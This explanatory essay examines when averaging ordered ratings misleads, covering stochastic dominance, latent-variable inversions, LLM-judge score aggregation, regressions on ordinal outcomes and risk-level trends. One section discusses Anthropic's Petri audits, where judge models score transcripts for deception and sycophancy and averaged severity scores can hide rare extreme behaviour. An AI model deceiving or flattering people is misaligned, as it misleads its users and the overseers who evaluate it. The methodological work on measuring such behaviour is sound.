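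Suppose each year in the two-year example had 1,000 independent cases, in the same proportions as the original five. With the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean rises from 2.4 to 2.6. The standard error of the difference is about 0.046, so the rise is more than four standard errors, which would be very unlikely by chance alone. With the codes 0, 8, 9 and 10, the mean falls from 8.4 to 5.8, a drop of about seventeen standard errors. Both calculations are correct, and Lord's statistician would be right to defend them.

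Besides what they show about the numerals, both tests support the conclusion that the mix of ratings changed between the two years. That conclusion is meaningful on an ordinal scale, because an increasing recoding can't make two identical sets of shares different or two different sets identical. But the two codings give opposite answers about whether the rated property increased or decreased on average, and both answers are highly statistically significant. Collecting another 10,000 cases would shrink the standard errors but would not resolve the contradiction. To choose between the answers, the analyst needs evidence from outside the test about how far apart the categories are.

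## When comparing average ratings gives the wrong answer

As Hand pointed out, every increasing recoding sometimes puts two averages in the same order. A short derivation shows exactly when this happens.

### Splitting an average into steps

Suppose evaluators sort a model's test runs into four categories with the codes *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and *c*₄. Every run counts for at least *c*₁. A run above category 1 adds the step *c*₂ − *c*₁, a run above category 2 also adds *c*₃ − *c*₂, and a run in category 4 adds *c*₄ − *c*₃ as well. A category 3 run therefore ends up at *c*₃, as it should. Averaging over all the runs multiplies each step by the share of runs that added it:

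average = *c*₁ + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*E*₁ + (*c*₃ − *c*₂)*E*₂ + (*c*₄ − *c*₃)*E*₃

Here the exceedance shares *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are the shares of runs above categories 1, 2 and 3, respectively. A scale with more categories has more steps and exceedance shares, but the formula keeps the same form. With the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4, every step is 1, so the average is 1 plus the sum of the exceedance shares.

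The ratings determine the exceedance shares, and the analyst chooses the steps. When two groups are coded the same way, *c*₁ cancels, so the difference between their averages is the sum, over the steps, of each step times the difference between the corresponding exceedance shares. Because the steps are always positive, a group whose exceedance share is at least as large for every category, and larger for at least one, has the higher average under every coding. This condition is the stochastic dominance that Hand described.

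If neither group stochastically dominates the other, changing the numbers assigned to the categories can always reverse the order of their average ratings. For example, if group P has the larger share of ratings above category 1 and group Q has the larger share above category 3, an analyst can give P the higher average by sufficiently widening the gap between the values for categories 1 and 2, or give Q the higher average by widening the gap between 3 and 4 instead. So when two groups' rating distributions differ, their averages keep the same order under every increasing recoding exactly when one group stochastically dominates the other.

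*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example, with and without dominance, in which 100 first-year Marines and 100 first-year college students report how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". The table converts the two sets of answers into exceedance shares and also gives the averages when the answers are coded 1 to 5.

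| Group | Above "never" | Above "rarely" | Above "sometimes" | Above "often" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines, with dominance | 70% | 45% | 25% | 10% | 2.50 |
| Students, with dominance | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 3.00 |
| Marines, without dominance | 60% | 45% | 40% | 30% | 2.75 |
| Students, without dominance | 95% | 83% | 64% | 20% | 3.62 |

In the upper pair, the students have the larger share in every column, so they are sadder on average under any coding. In the lower pair, the students' average is 0.87 points higher, but more of the Marines are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that comparing the averages is not meaningful in this case.

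The formula also shows how extreme a coding would have to be to reverse the order. If the lower three steps stay at 1 and the step from "often" to "always" is *s*, the students' lead is 0.35 + 0.38 + 0.24 − 0.10*s*, which is negative only when *s* is greater than 9.7. An analyst who is confident that the top step is less than nine times as large as each of the others can report that the students are sadder on average. Someone who regards constant sadness as a medical emergency may not be so confident. This calculation needs only the published shares.

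The lower pair fails the dominance test because 30 of 100 Marines and only 20 of 100 students are always sad, but that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be sampling error. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore compare four statistical models of the two groups. One allows any difference between the groups, one requires dominance, one requires a single shift along an underlying scale, and one treats the groups as identical. To measure how well the models predict the data, they use Bayes factors, which are ratios of the probabilities that two models give to the observed answers.

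### A lower latent mean and a higher average rating

When one set of ratings dominates another, the choice of codes doesn't change which has the higher average. The order of the averages can still differ from the order on the quantity underlying the ratings. Many statistical models of ratings assume such a quantity, called a latent variable, which is continuous and unobserved and determines which category a case falls into. The values that separate adjacent categories are called cut points.

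Suppose the danger of a model's behaviour is normally distributed across runs. Model A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model B has a slightly lower mean, −0.2, but varies much more, with a standard deviation of 3. Raters put a run in category 2 when its danger passes 1, in category 3 when it passes 2, and in category 4 when it passes 3. The share of A's runs above category 1 is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than 1, or 15.9%. For B, the cut point at 1 is 1.2 above the mean, or 0.4 standard deviations, so the share is 34.5%. The other shares are calculated the same way. Models C and D are included for comparison.

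| Model | Latent mean | Standard deviation | Above category 1 | Above category 2 | Above category 3 | Average rating, codes 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.18 |
| B | −0.2 | 3 | 34.5% | 23.2% | 14.3% | 1.72 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 36.9% | 25.2% | 15.9% | 1.78 |
| D | −2.8 | 3 | 10.3% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 1.18 |

B has a lower latent mean than A but a higher average rating, which is an inversion. More data would not remove it, because these are the averages that an unlimited number of runs would produce. Changing the codes would not remove it either, because B has the larger exceedance share at every category and therefore a higher average under any codes that increase with the category.

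The average ratings reverse the order because every cut point is at a level of danger that B's runs exceed more often than A's do. B's wide spread gives it more very dangerous runs than A and also more very harmless ones. Its runs exceed any level above 0.1 more often than A's and any level below 0.1 less often, and the cut points are at 1, 2 and 3. Very harmless runs go into category 1 together with slightly harmless ones, so B's extra very harmless runs don't offset its dangerous runs in the average.

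It is debatable whether the average rating is wrong here. About one in seven of B's runs reaches the top category, compared with about one in 740 of A's, so an evaluator deciding which model to release would have good reason to worry more about B, even though its latent mean is lower. If harm grows exponentially with the latent variable, so that a run at latent value *x* does *e*ˣ units of harm, the average harm per run is about 1.6 units for A and about 74 for B. The latent mean is therefore not automatically the right measure of danger, because the upper tail may be what matters. The average rating ranks the two models correctly by average harm in this example, but only because the cut points happen to be in the upper tail.

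### Errors in published comparisons

The best-known case against averaging ordered ratings is Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). They use "metric model" for any analysis that treats the category numbers as measured quantities, such as a comparison of means, a t-test or an ordinary linear regression. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". A Likert item is a statement that people rate on ordered categories, often from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article they found that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. *Ordinal Models*, a set of slides on the psychologist Matti Vuorre's website, gives the number of articles as 68.

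Besides inversions, Liddell and Kruschke demonstrate false alarms and misses. In a figure reproduced in Kruschke's blog post about the paper, all three errors result from differences in spread. In a false alarm, two groups have equal latent means but different average ratings, as models A and C do in the table above. In a miss, the latent means differ but the average ratings are equal, as with A and D. A larger sample makes a false alarm worse, because a t-test becomes more likely to detect the difference in average ratings even though the latent means are equal. Liddell and Kruschke add that there is no sure way to detect these errors while treating the categories as numbers. They recommend ordered-category models, which predict the probability of each category and estimate the spacing between categories instead of assuming it. They prefer the ordered probit model, which assumes a normally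 distributed latent variable.

They also applied both kinds of analysis to star ratings of films. *Ordinal Models* works through an example from such data, comparing films 5 and 10. A t-test gave film 10 a significantly higher mean rating, by 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.23. An ordered probit model that let the two films differ in spread gave film 10 a significantly lower latent mean, by 0.20, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.31. The slides acknowledge that this pair was cherry-picked and that nobody knows how often the two methods disagree in practice. The example shows that an inversion can occur in real data with ordinary sample sizes, but not that most published averages are misleading. A viewer who mainly wants to avoid a terrible film also might not care about the latent mean.

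Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ratings of each case "does not solve or even ameliorate" the errors. This is largely because averaging reduces noise, and noise doesn't cause the inversion. Suppose that raters judge models A and B on ten tests instead of one, and that every test has the cut points 1, 2 and 3. The average over ten tests varies less from sample to sample, but it still converges to 1.18 for A and 1.72 for B. Tests with different cut points would be more useful, especially if some of them separated slightly harmless runs from very harmless ones.

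Metric models can also use data inefficiently, even when they get the order right. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied human ratings of computer-generated text, such as scores from 1 to 6 for how natural a sentence sounds. They fitted ordered probit models to several existing sets of ratings to find realistic cut points and variation among raters and texts. They then simulated comparisons of two text generators, with 50, 100 or 500 texts each and 3 or 10 raters per text. The true difference between the generators ranged from a quarter of the average distance between cut points to the full distance. They simulated 100 experiments for each combination and counted how often each type of analysis found a significant difference.

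In every setting, the ordered model was more likely than the linear model to detect the difference, and its advantage was largest when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Small differences were common in the real data, where the estimated difference for 9 of the 12 systems was less than three quarters of the average distance between cut points. Howcroft and Rieser calculate that a study with 100 texts and three ratings per text would need an ordered model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless the ratings varied unusually little.

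These figures probably overstate the ordered model's advantage, because the ratings were simulated from a model of the same kind. The data therefore met the ordered model's assumptions exactly but violated those of the linear model. The cut points and variances came from real ratings, so the loss of power is a reasonable warning for similar studies, but the "half the data" figure does not apply to every comparison of the two methods.

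Researchers still often compare average ratings. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) reviewed 94 papers from CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 257 tests that compared several groups or factors on ordinal data, 71 were forms of analysis of variance, which compares means. The papers also reported 84 t-tests. Models designed for ordered categories appeared only ten times.

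### The defence of averaging

Defenders of averaging also have evidence, much of it older. Norman's 2010 defence of t-tests and similar methods, which Schnuerch and colleagues cite, appealed to studies going back to the 1930s in which these methods held up well with small samples, skewed data and rating scales. On this view, reviewers who reject a paper because it averages ratings are worrying about a problem that researchers have spent decades checking for and have not found.

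*Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales* (Carifio and Perla, 2008) defends the same practice. It cites simulations by Glass and colleagues in which the F-test, which analysis of variance uses to compare group means, was very robust to violations of its assumptions, except for unequal variances. Carifio and Perla say that even these had to be extreme before they biased the result. They also distinguish a single Likert item from a Likert scale, which is a sum of several related items. They argue that a sum of at least eight reasonably related items can be an interval scale even if each item is only ordinal, just as a molecule has properties that its atoms lack. Treating the sum as ordinal would prevent researchers from using more powerful methods, such as multiple regression and factor analysis.

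The robustness results are good evidence of how often a test wrongly reports a difference in average codes. That error rate, like the calculation in Lord's story of the football numbers, doesn't depend on what the codes measure. An inversion is a different kind of mistake, in which the average codes really do differ but the latent means differ in the opposite direction. The exception that Carifio and Perla allow matters most here, because model B's standard deviation is three times model A's and that difference produces the inversion.

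Critics sometimes underrate Carifio and Perla's argument about sums. Eight items usually have cut points in different places, so their sum separates cases that any single item would lump together. But adding items doesn't ensure that equal differences in the sum stand for equal differences in the property. And if all eight items have cut points in the same region, the sum, like each item, can't separate cases that differ only outside that region. The argument is also little help for a single rating of High or Critical. Carifio and Perla themselves write that researchers should only "very rarely" analyse one item alone, and Syiem and Velloso report that researchers largely agree not to use metric models for single items.

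Robitzsch (2020), in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, makes a more philosophical case. He writes about factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many questionnaire items by a few underlying variables. The usual ordered-category version assumes that a normal latent variable lies behind each item. Robitzsch argues that this assumption is often false as well, and that researchers rarely test it. Equal distances between categories are implausible, he admits, but so are distances that a model infers from how often people choose each category. He therefore considers the linear method as defensible as the ordered one for items with three to six categories, and says that the argument doesn't depend on the number of categories or on how skewed the answers are. (He makes an exception for items with only two categories.)

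Robitzsch also denies that simulations can settle the matter. If researchers generate data from a latent normal model, the ordered method will recover the truth and the linear one won't, but it would be easy to generate data for which the reverse is true. This objection applies to Howcroft and Rieser's simulations and to the example of models A and B. B's latent mean of −0.2 can't be read directly from its ratings. About two thirds of its runs are in category 1, and an ordered probit model would estimate where they lie by assuming that the latent values follow a normal curve even below the first cut point, where every run gets the same rating. If B's harmless runs were all only slightly below that cut point, its latent mean would be higher than A's, but its ratings would be the same.

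The objection weakens the case for ordered models but does little to support averages. If both methods rest on doubtful assumptions, an analyst still needs a reason to trust the one they used. That reason could come from external criteria, which Robitzsch says a scoring rule needs for support. For danger ratings, these could be records of actual harm. Without such evidence, the most secure conclusions are the ones that both methods support.

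Average ratings are likely to put two groups in the same order as their latent means if, for example, the groups have similar spreads. Davison and Sharma's result for scores that differ only by a shift carries over to latent distributions. The group with the higher mean exceeds every cut point more often, so the formula gives it a higher average, no matter how few categories there are. If model B's standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, its average would fall from 1.72 to 1.13, below A's 1.18. Many comparisons of similar groups are probably close to this condition, which may be why averages so often give the same answer as more careful methods.

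When spreads differ, comparing averages is reliable only if there are many categories and few cases fall in the lowest or highest one. If the raters of models A and B had cut points at every whole number from −10 to 10, they would have 22 categories. Both averages would then follow the latent means closely, and A's would correctly be higher by 0.2, because the very low ratings of very harmless runs would offset the high ratings of very dangerous ones. But this works only because the cut points are evenly spaced along the latent scale and cover nearly the whole range of behaviour. If all the cut points lay above 1, the harmless runs would all get the lowest rating, however much they differed.

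Under these conditions, the averages rank the models in the right order. Interpreting the size of a difference requires stronger assumptions, because equal shifts in the latent variable can change the average by different amounts in different parts of the scale. For example, if both models' latent distributions shift upward by 1 and keep a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the average ratings of A and B widens from 0.05 to 0.13, even though the latent gap is still 0.2. Such distortions matter for trends and interactions even when the ranking is right.

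### Averages of LLM-judge scores

Some of the best evidence for averaging comes from research on LLM judges. When a language model scores a text from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Researchers usually take the most likely score, but they can instead take the mean of the distribution. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the most likely score is 7 and the mean is 7.4.

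*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean score with the most likely score, using four judges and two collections of paired responses for which people had marked the better one. A method earned a full point for choosing the response that people preferred and half a point for a tie. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tried methods that use only the order of the scores. The quantile method compares the two score distributions at each percentile and measures the share of percentiles at which each response scores higher. The probability of superiority method draws a score at random from each distribution and compares how often each response wins. The table gives accuracies in percent for two of the judges when they scored each response separately, without first writing out their reasoning.

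| Method | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Mean, rounded to a whole score | 85.2 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Quantile method | 87.9 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 81.4 |

The mean is clearly better than the most likely score, but the two order-only methods are nearly as accurate as the mean, and once slightly more accurate. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the whole distribution, not from treating the distance between a 7 and an 8 as a measured quantity. Rounding the mean to a whole score removes much of the advantage because it creates ties between responses that the judge rated slightly differently. The mean does slightly better on a measure that also rewards well-calibrated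 confidence, beating both order-only methods in three of the four comparisons. Treating the codes as equally spaced seems to do little harm when choosing the better of two texts.

Other studies support taking the mean. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had judges score the same response several times and compared ways of combining the scores. The mean correlated more strongly with human ratings than the median, the most frequent score or a single deterministic score did. In one set of results, the correlation was 0.666 for the mean and 0.635 for the single score. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that scores computed from a judge's full distribution usually beat a single chosen score. But the best range of scores varied unpredictably with the judge and the dataset, which is a reason to be cautious about any particular set of numbers.

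*TrustJudge* (2025) explains the benefit by the information lost when a judge reports only its most likely score, since two different distributions can have the same one. The expected score, which is the mean of the distribution, can distinguish many of these distributions. But some very different distributions also have the same expected score. A judge that assigns all its probability to 5 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 9 both have an expected score of 5. If the score measures the severity of harm, most evaluators would want to distinguish these two cases.

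This problem grows when an evaluator averages severity over many transcripts. In an evaluation that included OpenAI's models, Anthropic had a version of Claude score each model's behaviour on several dimensions and plotted the average over all the interactions. Anthropic warned that the scores depended heavily on which behaviours a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts" brought out. In October 2025, it launched Petri, a public tool for such audits in which an "auditor" model simulates a scenario and a judge model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that the UK AI Security Institute also used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5.

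Anthropic's diagram of the tool shows scores from 0.0 to 1.0 for qualities such as deception and sycophancy. These scores look like measured fractions, but the distances between them have not been established either. According to *Petri*, a third-party summary of the method, the tests of Claude Mythos Preview used 362 scenarios and three judges from different companies, and averaged the scores over all investigations and judges. Using three judges reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks. But if all three agree that severe behaviour is rare and disagree on whether it deserves an 8 or a 10, their average is a compromise between ways of coding the behaviour rather than a measurement of its severity.

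These averages are likely to violate the conditions that make averaging safe. A well-behaved model should get the lowest score in most runs, and models may differ mainly in how often they do something extreme. Suppose a judge scores the severity of 1,000 transcripts from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 10. The first model gets a 1 in 990 runs and a 10 in the other 10. The second gets a 1 in 910 runs and a 2 in the other 90. Both average 1.09. The second model scores above 1 more often (9% of runs against 1%), but only the first ever scores above 2, so neither dominates. Their averages are equal only if the distance from 1 to 10 is exactly nine times the distance from 1 to 2, and the rubric gives no reason to think that it is.

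Average ratings can still help show when a model needs a closer look. If a new model's average deception score rises sharply on the same scenarios with the same judges, the mix of scores has changed, and someone should read the transcripts. A ranking is also fairly secure when one model has the larger exceedance share at every score. If that holds within each scenario, any weighting of the scenarios gives the same order, so the arbitrary choice of scenarios doesn't affect it. Evaluators can check this with the scores they already have, but readers who see only a published average can't.

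For rare and severe behaviour, evaluators can also look at the upper tail. Wang and colleagues found some benefit from a similar idea when judging text quality. One of their methods gave a response a low score if the judge saw even a 1% chance that it deserved one, and this often did better than the median. For severity, the equivalent would be to look at the highest scores. Anthropic's researchers looked for severe cases more directly in a later study of harmful behaviour by AI agents. They ran simulated deployments with Petri, read the transcripts themselves, and published those with compelling evidence of harm as individual case studies.

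## Linear regression and trends fitted to ordered ratings

Comparing two averages is the simplest kind of linear regression. The general method also handles predictors with many values, such as a release date, and several predictors at once. Many analysts still apply it to ordered ratings, entering the category numbers as the outcome. Syiem and Velloso counted 28 predictive models of ordinal data in their sample of papers, and 13 of them were linear regressions of some kind.

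The coefficient on a predictor estimates how much the average code changes when that predictor goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. Like an average, the coefficient depends on the coding, and an analyst can split it into steps in the same way.

### Splitting a coefficient into steps

Take three categories with the codes *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃. For each case, let *D*₁ be 1 if the rating is above category 1 and 0 otherwise, and let *D*₂ be 1 if it is above category 2 and 0 otherwise. The code of the case is then

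code = *c*₁ + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*D*₁ + (*c*₃ − *c*₂)*D*₂

Ordinary linear regression uses least squares, which picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Each coefficient works out to be a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors. So if the outcome is a sum of parts, an analyst can regress each part on the same predictors and add up the results. The constant *c*₁ affects only the intercept, which leaves

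*b* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*b*₁ + (*c*₃ − *c*₂)*b*₂

The coefficient *b*₁ comes from a separate regression with *D*₁ as the outcome. It estimates how much the share of cases above category 1 changes per unit of the predictor, and *b*₂ does the same for category 2. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) proves the result for any number of categories, building on earlier work by Kaiser and Vendrik, and extends it to regressions on repeated observations of the same people.

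Because the steps are always positive, if all the separate coefficients have the same sign, *b* has that sign under every coding. If two of them have opposite signs, an analyst can give *b* either sign by sufficiently widening the step whose coefficient has that sign. Checking this takes one extra regression per boundary between categories, so two for a three-category scale and nine for severity scores from 1 to 10.

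Suppose an institute rates 20 newly released models in each of three half-years. Developers release more and more small, cheap models, while their best models become more dangerous.

| Half-year | Below High | High | Critical | Share at High or above | Share at Critical | Average, codes 0, 1, 2 | Average, codes 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
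| 2 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 65% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 50% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The share at High or above falls by 15 percentage points per half-year, so *b*₁ is −0.15. The share at Critical rises by 10 points, so *b*₂ is 0.10. With equal steps of 1, the trend is −0.15 + 0.10, or −0.05 per half-year, and danger seems to be falling. If the step from High to Critical counts double, the trend is −0.15 + 0.20, or +0.05, and danger seems to be rising. The sign changes when the upper step is 1.5 times the lower one. An analyst can avoid choosing step sizes by reporting the two shares separately.

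### Evidence from research on life satisfaction

Economists have studied this problem most closely in surveys of life satisfaction, which often use a scale from 0 to 10. For years they relied on a finding by Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Frijters (2004), who compared linear regressions with models that assume only an order in *How Important is Methodology for the estimates of the determants of Happiness?* and found that the choice made little difference. Allowing for fixed effects mattered much more. These are stable differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament.

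Schroeder and Yitzhaki (2015) used the same German survey in *Revisiting the evidence for a cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, a working paper they published in revised form in 2017. They couldn't rebuild the sample exactly because the original code was lost, but they got similar estimates from West German workers in 1992–1997. With the usual codes, satisfaction rose with income and fell slightly with the number of children. When they recoded the scale to shrink the differences between low levels of satisfaction and stretch those between high levels, satisfaction appeared to fall with income and rise with the number of children.

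Schroeder and Yitzhaki found that reversals were less common in regressions that compared each person only with himself or herself in other years. In those regressions, the coefficients for income and children kept their signs under this recoding, although some estimates gained or lost statistical significance. They warn that reversals can happen there too.

Schroeder and Yitzhaki also explain why agreement between linear and ordered models is weak reassurance. The usual ordered models assume that a predictor moves the shares above all the categories in the same direction. If the shares move in opposite directions, the model can still show a clear effect. They compared people of German and non-German origin in each year from 2005 to 2012, and an ordered model found a significant difference in five of the eight years. In three of those five, neither group dominated the other. They also compared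 mathematics scores between pairs of OECD countries, and in 273 of 561 comparisons neither country dominated the other.

These counts show that the conditions for a reversal are common. They give little indication of how strange a coding would have to be to produce one, since two distributions may cross only slightly, in a part of the scale that few people use. Bloem (2021), in *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?*, proposed a more graded check, in which an analyst specifies a range of plausible recodings, estimates the effect under each, and reports the resulting bounds. Bloem applied it to several published studies, including work on the slave trade and trust in Africa. How far the bounds can be trusted depends on the analyst's reasons for treating some recodings as plausible and others as not.

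### How far the coding has to bend

Kaiser and Lepinteur provide a measure of how uneven a coding is and some evidence about how much unevenness is plausible. Their measure, which they call the cost, is the standard deviation of the steps between adjacent categories divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. With three categories, it is the difference between the two steps, each expressed as a share of the full range. In the example of the 60 models, the trend reverses once the steps take up 40% and 60% of the range, a cost of 0.20.

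To find out how people use the scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and America to answer a life-satisfaction question from 0 to 10 and then place the categories on a line, spaced as they had understood them. The categories started in random positions so that the display wouldn't suggest equal spacing. After excluding people who failed the attention or comprehension checks and correcting for low-effort dragging, they found an average cost of 0.17. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a cost above 0.5. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. One of them compared people's ratings of their own height, from 0 to 10, with their height in centimetres.

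They then reanalysed 73 papers on well-being, published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025, with 28,522 coefficients. Another 24 papers qualified, but their data were missing or protected. For each coefficient, they looked for the least uneven recoding that would reverse its sign. For the estimates that mattered to a paper's conclusions, they also looked for the least uneven recoding that would change whether the estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level.

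| What changes | Any increasing recoding | Recodings with a cost of about 0.15 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, all coefficients | 60% | 25% |
| A significant main estimate loses significance | 24% | 15% |
| An insignificant main estimate gains significance | 60% | 30% |

The 60% figure for signs overstates the problem, because about four fifths of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers didn't print, and many are close to zero. When a predictor has no real effect, chance will usually give the separate coefficients a mixture of signs. Plausible recodings reversed almost none of the main estimates that were significant at the 5% level. Estimates from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, were also harder to reverse than those for ordinary personal characteristics.

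Statistical significance was less robust. About 85% of the main estimates with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under recodings in the plausible range, while 95% of those below 0.001 stayed below 0.05 under every possible recoding. Well-being scales are no more sensitive to recoding than other scales. In the five top journals, a recoding could reverse the sign of 41% of coefficients for well-being, 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

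These results largely support using linear regression to find the direction of a strong effect, but its estimates of the relative sizes of effects are much less reliable. In a regression on 1.2 million American survey responses, the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment was about $226,000 a year when the steps between ratings were treated as equal. Recodings with a cost of up to 0.20 gave estimates from $186,000 to $312,000, although none could change the sign of the effect of either unemployment or income.

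Applying the 0.20 limit to risk ratings would be a mistake. It comes from people explaining how they used a numbered scale with eleven categories, and numbering encourages people to space the categories equally. OpenAI's three cyber categories have no numbers, and nobody has asked the company's evaluators how far apart they take High and Critical to be. On a three-category scale, a cost of 0.20 allows one step to be at most 1.5 times the other. A scale on which Critical is ten times as far above High as High is above the bottom category has a cost of 0.82.

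### Interactions and acceleration

The choice of codes can cause more serious errors when an analyst asks, as analysts often do, whether one effect is larger than another. Suppose evaluators test an old model and a new one, with and without internet tools, and rate each result from 1 to 4. Tools move the old model from category 1 to category 2, and the new one from 2 to 4. With the codes 1, 2, 3, 4, tools raise the new model's score twice as much as the old one's, a pattern that statisticians call an interaction. With the codes 1, 2, 2.5, 3, tools add one point to both models and the interaction disappears. With the codes 1, 5, 6, 7, tools add four points to the old model and only two to the new one.

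Geoffrey Loftus's *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978) makes this point about memory experiments, where recall scores may not rise in equal steps with the strength of a memory. An interaction remains under every increasing recoding if tools raise the new model's rating and lower the old one's, or if the new model ranks higher than the old one without tools and lower with them. When neither kind of crossing occurs in a table of two models and two conditions, as in the example, some increasing recoding removes the interaction.

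Acceleration is an interaction of time with itself, because a year brings more progress later than it did earlier. Suppose the danger of new models follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises steadily from 0 to 1 to 2 over three years. Raters use three categories, with cut points at 0 and 2.

| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First change | Second change |
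|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above category 1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 34.1 points | 13.6 points |
| Share above category 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 13.6 points | 34.1 points |
| Average, codes 0, 1, 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average, codes 0, 1, 3 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Average, codes 0, 2, 3 | 1.02 | 1.84 | 2.45 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Both shares rise every year, so the trend is upward under any coding. But the share above category 1 is rising more slowly as it nears 100%, while the share above category 2 is still low and rising faster. Whether the overall trend appears to slow down or speed up therefore depends on the size of the steps the analyst assigns between categories. Ratings will often behave like this when models move from the bottom of a scale toward the top, even if the underlying progress is steady.

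Curved patterns can be robust to recoding when the data support them at every category. In the American regression, satisfaction fell with age and then rose, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that no increasing recoding could reverse the sign of either age term. An analyst who claims that risk ratings are accelerating could run the same check by fitting a squared time term to the share of ratings above each category.

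### When the rating is the predictor

The problem changes when the rating is a predictor, for example of the number of security incidents in the six months after a model's release. A straight line fitted to the category numbers assumes that each step up the scale adds the same number of incidents. Suppose models below High average 2 incidents, those at High average 3, and those at Critical average 8, with equally many models in each group. A line fitted to the codes 0, 1, 2 has a slope of 3 and predicts 4.3 incidents at High, well above the actual average of 3.

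The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each category, which gives 2, 3 and 8 under any coding. But with many categories and few models, the estimates become noisy, and some may fall where everyone expects them to rise. Bürkner and Charpentier (2020), in *Modelling monotonic effects of ordinal predictors in Bayesian regression models*, keep the estimates in order without fixing their spacing. Their model splits the total effect into an average effect per step and a set of shares, which are the fractions of the total that each step accounts for. In the example, the average is 3 incidents per step, and the shares are one sixth for the step up to High and five sixths for the step from High to Critical.

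This spacing applies only to the outcome in the regression. If High models took much longer to secure than lower-rated ones, and Critical models only slightly longer than High ones, a regression on the time spent would put most of the distance in the step up to High. The Bayesian method also needs a prior assumption about each step's share of the distance, and with a dozen models that assumption may affect the estimates as much as the data do.

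### From High to Critical in 208 days

Two cybersecurity classifications from 2026 do not establish that cyber capability is rising by one level every seven months. On 5 February, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its launches that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Astra received a Critical rating on 1 September.

The 208 days between those dates are a measured quantity, but the "one level" isn't. With the codes 0, 1, 2, a line through the two points rises by 1.8 a year, and with the codes 0, 1, 10 it rises by 15.8. The line would reach the next level in late March 2027, but OpenAI has no level above Critical.

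The top of the scale also distorts the slope. Adding GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical in November, to the other two models lowers the fitted trend from 1.8 to 1.4 steps a year, so a third very capable model makes progress look slower. Every launch before February falls in the bottom category, so a chart of levels shows no progress over years in which models improved a great deal. The categories also don't distinguish positions within High, so the 208 days could cover most of the distance to Critical if GPT-5.3-Codex was only just High, or little of it if the model was nearly Critical.

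A better approach is to analyse the time until a developer first reaches a given level, because this duration doesn't depend on the numbers used to code the levels. The methods for doing this are called survival analysis, and medical researchers use them to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Survival analysis can include developers that haven't reached the level yet, whose waiting times are known only to exceed the time observed so far.

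Suppose analysts follow five developers, all starting below High. Three reach High after 6, 10 and 15 months. One stops publishing ratings after 12 months while still below High, and one is still below it after 24. Each time a developer reaches High, the standard Kaplan–Meier method calculates the proportion of developers still being followed that remain below it, then multiplies these proportions together. Four of five remain below High at month 6, and three of four at month 10. The developer that stopped publishing is no longer counted at month 15, when one of the remaining two stays below High. The estimated share still below High is therefore 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 30%. Leaving out the developer that stopped publishing would give 25%, and treating it as if it had stayed below High throughout would give 40%.

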